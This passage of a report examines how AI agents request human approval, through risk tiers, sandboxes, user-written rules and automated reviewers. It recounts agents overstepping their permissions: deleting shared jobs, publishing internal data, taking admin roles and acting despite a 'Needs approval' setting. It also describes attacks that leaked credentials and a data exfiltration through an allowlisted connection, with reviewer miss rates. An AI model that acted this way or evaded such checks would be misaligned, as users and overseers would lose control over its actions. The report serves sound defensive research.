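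An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that forwarded 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that forwarded 26% kept the reviewer fresh for about the first 100. With enough routine actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both guards.

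*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload for each risk level and time period. If requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Under such a limit, an agent that may interrupt a user ten times a day should use those interruptions for the ten actions with the highest p × L × d, even if an eleventh would pass the test on its own.

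### What makes an action risky

A few features of an action give a good idea of whether p and L are high or low, even though nobody can put an exact value on them for every command.

The first is whether the user can reverse the action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early web-browsing agent, sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Its example is a task to buy shoes. Searching for shoes changes nothing, but buying them may leave the user with the wrong pair, so the agent needs safeguards such as confirmation at that point. The user could return the shoes, so L is the postage and inconvenience, not the full price. An undo also works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A user can recover a folder that stays in the trash for 30 days, but not if they first look for it after two months.

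An action's reach matters because a mistake outside the user's own environment can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. In another incident, an agent tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors.

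The sensitivity of the data also affects L, especially when the agent sends the data somewhere. Anthropic reports that an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Deleting the public page afterwards wouldn't bring L down to zero, because strangers could already have copied the report.

How well an action fits the request mainly affects p. Someone asked an agent at Anthropic to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The tool was right for the job, but the role gave far more access than the user wanted. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. A check on permissions alone would miss such actions, because p depends on what the user asked for.

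Anthropic graded real sessions for harm on two scales, one for severity and one for how explicitly the user had requested the action. An overwritten scratch file scored 0 for severity, and a leak of a company's entire source code scored 10. The two scales correspond roughly to L and p. Both matter, because even a severe action may not warrant a confirmation request. If a user types "delete draft.txt" and the agent proposes to delete that file, asking again mostly repeats the instruction. The case for asking is stronger if the agent chose the file itself.

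The last feature is uncertainty. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder that is 99% likely to hold temporary files worth $1 and 1% likely to hold the only copy of work worth $20,000. The typical loss is $1, but the average is about $201. If there is a 5% chance that the user doesn't want the deletion, a request prevents about $1.71 of expected loss on average, so it is worth spending 45 cents on. An agent that considered only the typical loss would never ask. It would be better for the agent to check first whether another copy exists, which takes none of the user's time and may make the request unnecessary.

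People also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. Overall agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.52). Real people may agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but an agent with the same default for everyone will probably ask some users for confirmation too often and others too rarely.

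### Sorting actions into tiers

Estimating p, L and d for each action is impractical, so designers can group actions into tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate based on reversibility and impact. It first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person.

Two further tiers would reduce interruptions. The agent can take some actions without asking, as long as it records them, and hold others until the user has time to review several together.

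| Tier | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The action changes nothing and sends nothing out | Search the files in the user's project |
| Run and log | The user can easily undo the action, and it affects only their own work | Edit a source file that has a saved earlier version |
| Batch for later | The action needs a decision, but other work can continue in the meantime | Send ten drafted replies to customers |
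| Ask now | The action is hard to undo, affects others or goes beyond the request, and the work can't continue without it | Delete branches from a shared server |
| Never | The remaining risk is too high even after a person approves | Send passwords to an unknown address |

The second tier depends on a usable undo and on someone checking the log before the undo expires. Otherwise, the log can only help explain a loss afterwards.

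Batching reduces the number of interruptions but not the number of decisions. A user who reviews ten replies together stops other work once instead of ten times, and can spot the one that differs from the rest. But if one button approves the whole batch, the user may read the first two replies and send all ten. Batches should therefore be small and exclude actions that could cause a severe loss.

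The top tier needs a firm rule because a weighted sum can justify almost any action if the expected benefit is large enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes a formula that adds up an action's benefits and subtracts penalties for interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy, but it leaves authorisation out of this trade-off. If it is unclear whether an agent is authorised to take an action that affects the outside world, the agent may ask for permission but may not act, however useful the action seems.

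Approval in the middle of a task isn't enough to permit an action in the "never" tier. The user can still do the job personally or change the setting beforehand. Either takes more thought than clicking yes, and doing the job personally also removes the risk that the agent does something slightly different from what the user approved. These restrictions slow some legitimate work, so the tier should contain only actions for which the delay is clearly worthwhile. The hospital trial that blocked warfarin orders shows how a barrier can cause harm when the forbidden action is sometimes necessary.

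### Why a fixed table isn't enough

The same action can belong in different tiers depending on the circumstances. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of deleting every ".tmp" file in a project folder. These files are usually temporary, but some programs may keep unsaved work in them, so whether the deletion is safe depends on how the user works. Similarly, sending code to a server is routine if the server is private to the team but a leak if it is public.

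A command's name also may not show what it does, as with the setup script in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Even a file edit can be hard to reverse if another program automatically publishes every change, because customers may see the mistake before the user does. A sorter therefore needs to check an action's likely effects, including where data will go and what else it will trigger.

A table that considers each action separately also misses the combined risk of a series of small actions. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 without asking, and it misunderstands a task and makes 40 purchases of $20 each. A request would prevent only about 3 cents of expected loss per purchase (0.01 × 20 × 0.17), so the agent never asks. But because the purchases come from the same misunderstanding, they are probably all wanted or all unwanted. Taken as one action worth $800, they have an expected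 loss of $8, and a request would prevent $1.36 of it. A limit on total spending since the last review would catch this.

Spending is easy to add up, but other chains of actions are harder to detect. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, each step was allowed on its own, and only the combination broke the user's instructions. To catch it, a sorter would need a record of what the agent had copied into the file. One cautious approach is to move an action up a tier once the agent has handled confidential data, so that an email it could have sent freely at the start of a task now needs approval. This would also interrupt people over some harmless emails.

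More detailed tiers can handle more of these cases. Huang and Zhou note that coarse categories block safe actions, but very fine ones are a burden to maintain. Someone has to update the rules whenever the agent gains a new tool. A user who can't predict which actions will trigger a request may also find it hard to tell whether a missing request is a fault.

### When to ask

How disruptive an interruption is depends on when it comes. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer emails before opening the calendar, up to a point. LookOut used this pattern to wait until the user had probably finished reading. An agent could hold a question until the user pauses, as long as it has other work to do. It could also ask at the start about any decisions it already knows it will need.

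How late an agent can safely interrupt the user depends on whether the user can undo the action. The agent has to ask before it deletes the only copy of a file. If it is editing a document with saved earlier versions, the user can check the result after several edits, which gives them more to see at once and means fewer interruptions.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) modelled how often such checks should happen. They first watched eight people use three commercial or public agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work. When the result was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

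More frequent checks take time but leave less to redo after a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step task. As in the researchers' simulation of image editing, the agent takes ten seconds to redo a step and the user takes ten seconds for each check. If the user checks only at the end, the agent spends 110 seconds redoing 11 steps. If the user also checks after steps 4 and 8, the agent spends only 30 seconds redoing steps 2 to 4. The two extra checks take 20 seconds and save 80 seconds of rework.

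If the mistake comes at step 12, the agent redoes one step with or without the extra checks. The checks then help only by narrowing the search for the mistake. The user looks through four steps instead of 12, which saves 24 seconds at three seconds a step and barely makes up for the time spent on the checks.

The model weighs these possibilities by their probability. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish the task is

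T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [R(m) + B(m − 1)]

Here C is the time the check takes, B(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k, and R(m) is the time to find the error at step m, explain the correction and redo the work up to j. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j. For example, if each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that four steps in a row are all right is 66%, and the chance that the first error is at the third step is 8.1% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

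The algorithm starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backward to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. It places checks closer together where mistakes are more likely, and farther apart when confirming takes longer or when finding a mistake and redoing the work takes less time.

The researchers then tested this schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred the single check. Most also disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

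Intermediate checks helped mainly when the mistake came early, cutting the total time by about 29%. They saved about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. This supports checking more often at the start of a task, when the agent may have misunderstood the goal and every later step would build on the error.

The study compared a few checks with one check at the end. It didn't include a group that approved every step, so it doesn't show how much better the schedule is than the constant requests that coding agents often make. A separate simulation varied the number of checks and found that tasks took longer with either very few or very many. The study's sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would still read the checks carefully after weeks of use.

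The results depend on an agent that makes many mistakes. The researchers assumed that each step was right 87.5% to 93% of the time, which gives only about a one-in-three chance of completing a task without an error. They based these figures on their own early runs of agents, so the error rates may be too high for newer models. In the test, six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. When the researchers simulated a 16-step task, their model placed a check after nearly every step if accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, if accuracy was 99%.

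That schedule would save the most time, but it could be dangerous because the model includes only time. If an agent is 99% accurate and one of its 16 steps is a $50,000 payment, the only check comes after the payment, when the money may already have gone to the wrong account. The interruption rule would still require the agent to ask before paying, or leave the payment to the user. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that future versions add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

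## Can advance rules, sandboxes or automated reviewers replace approval requests?

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. Developers have three main substitutes for approval requests. Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do, advance rules allow or block a whole type of action at once, and automated reviewers approve or reject actions in the user's place.

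### Sandboxes

A sandbox makes it less important to know what a command will do. For example, the operating system stops a project's setup script from changing files outside the project folder or contacting an unapproved server, whatever code the script contains.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes these two boundaries in Claude Code. Commands can change files in the current folder but not elsewhere. Internet traffic passes through a separate program, called a proxy, which checks the address and asks the user about new ones. The limits also cover any program that a command starts. Anthropic argues that each boundary depends on the other, because an agent could send out the user's login keys without the network limit, and could break out of the sandbox and gain network access without the file limit.

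Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. A summary of the original announcement, *claude code sandboxing*, attributes the figure to internal testing. At that rate, a user would see 16 requests instead of 100, though the reduction may differ for people whose work needs more network access than the tests did.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not safety. Fewer harmless requests should make dangerous ones easier to catch, but Anthropic doesn't report whether users do catch more of them.

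A sandbox can still prevent harm when both the user and the model miss an attack. In a security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude Code sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

But a sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent confined to a project folder can still delete the project. Data can also leave through any connection the sandbox permits. An outside researcher showed that files could leave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, through a connection to Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs that connection to function, so the address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It now treats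 approving an address as approving everything an agent could do there.

Many sandboxes also allow exceptions, which bring approval requests back. In Claude Code, a tired user can still approve a command that runs outside the sandbox. Most Cowork users aren't programmers and can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic originally ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and gave no part of the system authority to grant exceptions. This comes closer to replacing approval requests than a sandbox that allows exceptions, although the user still chose which folder the agent could reach.

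### The upkeep a sandbox needs

In its article on auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users may also have to do some setup before the sandbox works, such as installing two extra packages on Linux.

Isolation can cause other problems. When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent outside it and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies run on their computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

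Users may abandon a sandbox if nobody maintains its boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with OpenAI's Codex, whose default sandbox often stopped for ordinary network requests and simple scripts. The restrictions frustrated users, and some switched to a mode with no sandbox.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, recommends changing what Codex is allowed to do on its own when too many routine actions need review. A user might allow access to a particular folder or a precise command, such as one that runs a project's tests, but shouldn't allow every command that starts with "python".

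### Rules that users write in advance

Advance rules let a user decide what an agent may do before a task starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested such rules with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

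One group approved or refused every action. For the second, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and sending ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

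| | Approve every action | Model sorts the requests | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with sorted requests, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

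The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81.4%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach in total:

| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

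When the assistant asked, these participants approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see requests in it. But that can't explain the whole difference, since these participants blocked less overreach than the other group even when the actions stopped by "never" rules are counted. They may have assumed that a request was acceptable because their rules hadn't blocked it, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

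Choosing "never" for private information would have blocked both actions that involved it. Both were overreach, so the rule wouldn't have stopped anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it. If the other 25 had done the same, the group would have blocked another 36 cases of overreach, raising its blocking rate from 39.6% to 54.3%. But participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and "ask" may have seemed the cautious choice.

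Some participants also approved actions they had earlier rejected in principle. In 56 cases of overreach, the participant had answered "never" to a question about a similar situation before the task, but then set the rule to "ask". Participants approved 24 of these actions.

Reducing the requests from 18 to 10 didn't increase blocking either. Sorting raised the share of requests that were overreach from 39% to 70%, which should have made overreach easier to catch. But 18 requests are probably too few to tire anyone, and overreach was common even without sorting, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a sorter reduced hundreds of mostly harmless requests to a handful. The gap between 59.7% and 53.9% is also small for groups of this size and could be due to chance.

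Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and mistakes had no real consequences. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The four categories were broad, and people might choose "allow" or "never" more often if they could set a spending limit or name a recipient. The experiment is good evidence that an "ask" option can undermine advance rules, but weaker evidence against advance rules in general.

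### Reusing an approval within limits

Users can also set narrower rules during a task, as they approve requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that turns these approvals into limited rules. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent search a sales folder for prices. With an ordinary "always allow" setting for the search tool, the agent could later search the user's entire home folder without asking. ConLeash lets the user limit the approval to, for example, one file or the whole sales folder.

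It describes each action by four features: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does. A new action runs without a request only if all four fall within an earlier approval. Suppose the user has approved reading non-sensitive files in the sales folder, with the results staying in the conversation. Then:

- reading another non-sensitive file in that folder runs without a request
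- deleting a file there triggers a request because the effect is different
- reading a file in the home folder triggers a request because the location is different
- emailing a file from the sales folder triggers a request because the destination is different.

Users can also write firm prohibitions, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to anyone external. A language model translates actions and prohibitions into these terms, and a conventional program then applies the rules. The program always gives the same decision for the same description, but the language model may describe an action wrongly.

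Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission system. They chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited one in 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary system. Because of earlier approvals, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a request. Fifteen of the sixteen preferred ConLeash. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

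These results show that people will commit to a rule if its limits are clear and they set it while looking at a real action, but they don't show that people refuse dangerous actions more often. ConLeash asks the user again when an action crosses a limit, and Yan's participants approved most of the overreach they were asked about.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Of 1,435 actions, 291 went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash, which flags any action outside the earlier approval, detected 278 of them (95.5%). Those detections alone would lead to between five and six approval requests per session. Claude Code's auto mode blocked only six of the 291, but it is meant to stop dangerous actions, and many of the 291 may have been harmless. ConLeash's language model took an average of 4.7 seconds to describe each action, which adds more than two minutes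 to a session of about 29 actions. The researchers expect that preparing some descriptions in advance would remove most of this delay.

Organisations can also write rules for their staff, as OpenAI (2026) describes doing for its own engineers. Its rules let Codex inspect proposed code changes without approval, and can block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. Administrators can impose requirements that users can't override. A security team can write more precise rules than the four categories in Yan's experiment, and one person's habit of choosing "ask" has less effect. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how much harm its rules prevent.

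### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explains:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because users can normally review and undo them.
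- A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the results of earlier actions because they may contain hostile text. Without those results, if an agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

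Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In March 2026 it reported:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more overreach through. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions are overreach. The first stage alone would block about 19 of them along with 848 harmless actions, so 2% of its blocks would be correct. With both stages, the reviewer would block about 17 cases of overreach and 40 harmless actions, so 29% of its blocks would be correct.

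The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample may leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a set of code changes, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

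A false block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Newer tests of auto mode

By August 2026, Anthropic had compared auto mode with paid testers and hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find attacks that auto mode missed. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. But these attacks were artificial, so the 7% can't be compared with the earlier 17% for real overreach.

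An independent test produced much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent should change or how much risk was acceptable. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%). Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewing model. Edits inside a project run without review, and some of them did things the user hadn't authorised. Among the 160 actions that the model did review, it still missed 70% of those it should have blocked.

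The researchers chose unclear requests on purpose, so we can't assume that auto mode misses 81% of danger in ordinary use. Another Claude model also did much of the labelling, with people checking its work. But overreach often starts with a vague instruction, as with the user who asked an agent to clean up old branches. An automated reviewer seems least reliable when it has to infer what the user meant, which is also when asking the user could help most.

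### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI combines its reviewer more closely with a sandbox. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and a second agent reviews only requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
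| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. The sandbox removed the need to review 93% of actions. OpenAI calls these figures illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's setup.

Despite the low number of denials, some of the 713 approvals may have been wrong. To estimate how often the reviewer catches harmful actions, OpenAI tested it on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of the actions prompted by certain kinds of hostile instructions. Including other kinds of hostile instructions, such as those meant to destroy data, lowered the second figure to 90.2%, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses less serious. If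 the reviewer also caught 90.3% of the harmful actions it reviewed among the 10,000, and all seven denials were correct, it would have let through about one harmful action. It would also have missed any harm from the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, which it didn't review.

Auto-review receives the results of the agent's earlier actions, which auto mode's reviewer does not. These results give auto-review more context but expose it to any hostile text they contain. It doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning.

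Anthropic commissioned a comparison of its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, using attacks that were new to both companies' agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without it, so auto mode could make little difference. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the share of successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so they may be out of date.

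Automated reviewers can be misled into approving harmful actions, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee of safety.

### Opaque decisions and loss of control

A person who refuses a request usually knows why, but when a model decides, the user may not know that a decision took place. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users of the commercial agents often had to choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer they could barely control.

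The clearest example was the Claude chatbot, which sometimes went ahead without asking even when the researchers had selected its "Needs approval" setting. In one case it created a draft email and explained that it had inferred permission from the user's message. Users couldn't turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool completely. A draft email is harmless, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to see every request. Codex had a visible setting for automated review, which was off by default, but it applied to every tool or none, so a user couldn't let the reviewer handle web requests while keeping decisions about email.

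Participants in the ConLeash study were also wary of automated review. Fourteen of the 16 said they would use auto mode only for low-stakes tasks. When the researchers described a case in which auto mode would allow an action and ConLeash would ask, all 16 preferred ConLeash. They were judging a description, though, and might feel differently after several weeks of requests.

The developers have partly answered this objection. Anthropic lets Claude Code users switch auto mode off and lets organisations add actions that the reviewer must never approve. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets users edit it. A user can also approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again. OpenAI logs what the agent did and which actions were approved, so its security team can investigate.

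These measures give the most control to people who know about them. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, so many people will use an automated reviewer they didn't choose. Users can read the reviewer's policy but still can't predict a particular decision, because the model has to interpret both the policy and the user's words. Fixed rules are more predictable, but someone has to write them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals, and none fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that always gives the same answer.

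### Do people lose the ability to oversee?

The longer-term objection is that people who rarely make decisions get worse at making them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, but still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the rare and difficult cases that need the most skill.

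They apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who lets an agent write most of their code may gradually get worse at spotting its mistakes. Developers may worsen the problem if they treat approval as a sign of success when training new models. A tired user tends to approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training could produce more plans like that, whether or not they are good.

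The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. Some of the evidence it cites is indirect, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It cites no study that followed users of automated reviewers to see whether their judgement declined. The paper also criticises constant approval requests for causing fatigue. Its proposed remedies include letting agents take some actions without approval, grouping related actions for review, and having people regularly do the work without AI.

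Automated review could still make this problem worse. In OpenAI's example, the user makes three decisions in 10,000 actions. Each decision may come after hours of work that the user hasn't followed. It concerns an action that the reviewer has already refused and for which the agent couldn't find an alternative. The user is more likely to take such a request seriously than the 700th routine one, but may not know enough to answer it well.

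The developers mainly reply that users can't realistically be expected to review every action carefully. Anthropic says many users avoid requests by letting an agent run without any checks, and that auto mode is much safer than this. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate reviewer has a narrower job than the working agent, which is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a safety limit as an obstacle. These are good arguments about the risk of the next action, but they leave open whether users will still be able to judge an agent's work after years of automated review.

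Mitchell and colleagues also consider the argument that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. This works best for common, reversible actions, where mistakes soon become visible. A good record is much weaker evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters. If an agent takes 1,000 actions without a serious error, its true error rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean about 30 serious errors in the next 10,000 actions.

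## How should an approval request be written, and how can one tell that it is still read?

Sandboxes and automated reviewers leave fewer decisions to people, but the remaining ones tend to be difficult. Each approval request therefore has to contain what the user needs to judge the action, and somebody has to check that users still read the requests.

### What the user needs to know

A user needs to know what the action will change, who and what it will affect, whether they can undo it, and whether they asked for it. Practitioners already use some of this information when they have it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 81.3% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant access with clear limits, and 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. But 25.2% focus on the command or the title, which often includes none of this information.

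Take the agent that a user told to "clean up old branches". Suppose its request consists of this line:

`git branch -r | grep old | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete`

The command lists the branches on the shared server, picks those with "old" in their names and deletes them. A programmer could understand all of that and still not know which branches would disappear. A branch named "threshold-alerts", for example, also contains "old". A clearer request might look like this:

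| What the user needs to know | What the request shows |
|---|---|
| Effect | Delete 14 branches from the team's shared server, including threshold-alerts (see full list) |
| Who and what it affects | The whole team. Colleagues created six of these branches, and one colleague changed threshold-alerts yesterday |
| Undo | No automatic undo. Four branches contain work that isn't in the main version |
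| Fit with the task | You wrote "clean up old branches". You didn't mention the server |
| Choices | Delete these 14, delete only the copies on your computer, or leave the server alone for the rest of this task |

These facts shouldn't come from the agent's own description of the action, because an agent that misunderstood the task may also misdescribe what it is doing. Ordinary software can list the matching branches and look up who created them without deleting anything. It should check the details again just before the action runs. Otherwise the agent may delete branches that weren't on the list the user approved.

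The line about undoing the action matters because many losses are permanent. Of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that showed whether users could recover from the damage, 40% involved an irreversible partial or total loss.

Some commands, such as a setup script that runs unfamiliar code, have effects that nobody can list in advance. The same paper describes YoloFS, a file system that lets the command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and keeps or discards the changes. YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

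Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. The changes from the other three stayed on hold, so the outcome would depend on whether the user read the final list carefully. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less.

### Showing what the steps add up to

A clear description of the next step can still hide a danger that comes from earlier ones. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the user wanted the auditor to receive summary totals only, but the agent had filled an ordinary-looking file with raw invoices. Their November 2026 paper proposes a request with four parts:

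- the user's original instruction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient
- one statement of what the action and the earlier steps do together
- links to the recorded events behind that statement.

For the invoices, the statement says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with the instruction quoted above it.

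In their experiment with 80 volunteers, the group with the full log and the group with the four-part request saw exactly the same facts, so comparing the two shows the effect of arranging those facts well. Replacing a short description with the four-part request cut dangerous approvals by 30.8 percentage points, of which 22.5 came with the extra facts and the other 8.3 with the better arrangement.

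The arrangement's benefit is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, it reduced dangerous approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, where participants approved seven of 30 requests with each version. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress these chains too much and that a diagram could work better.

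The statement must also be correct. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software behind the requests identified 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven, reported incomplete evidence for six, and wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. A user who has learned to rely on the statement might overlook the dangers it omits. Hossain and colleagues call for a study of whether people notice a wrong summary.

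They also let the monitor block actions by itself. This reduced successful attacks from 52 to six in 120 runs with one agent, and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The attacks were artificial and the agents used small models, but the result suggests it is sensible to let software block clear violations and have people decide cases where the evidence is incomplete.

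### Plans, steps and refusals

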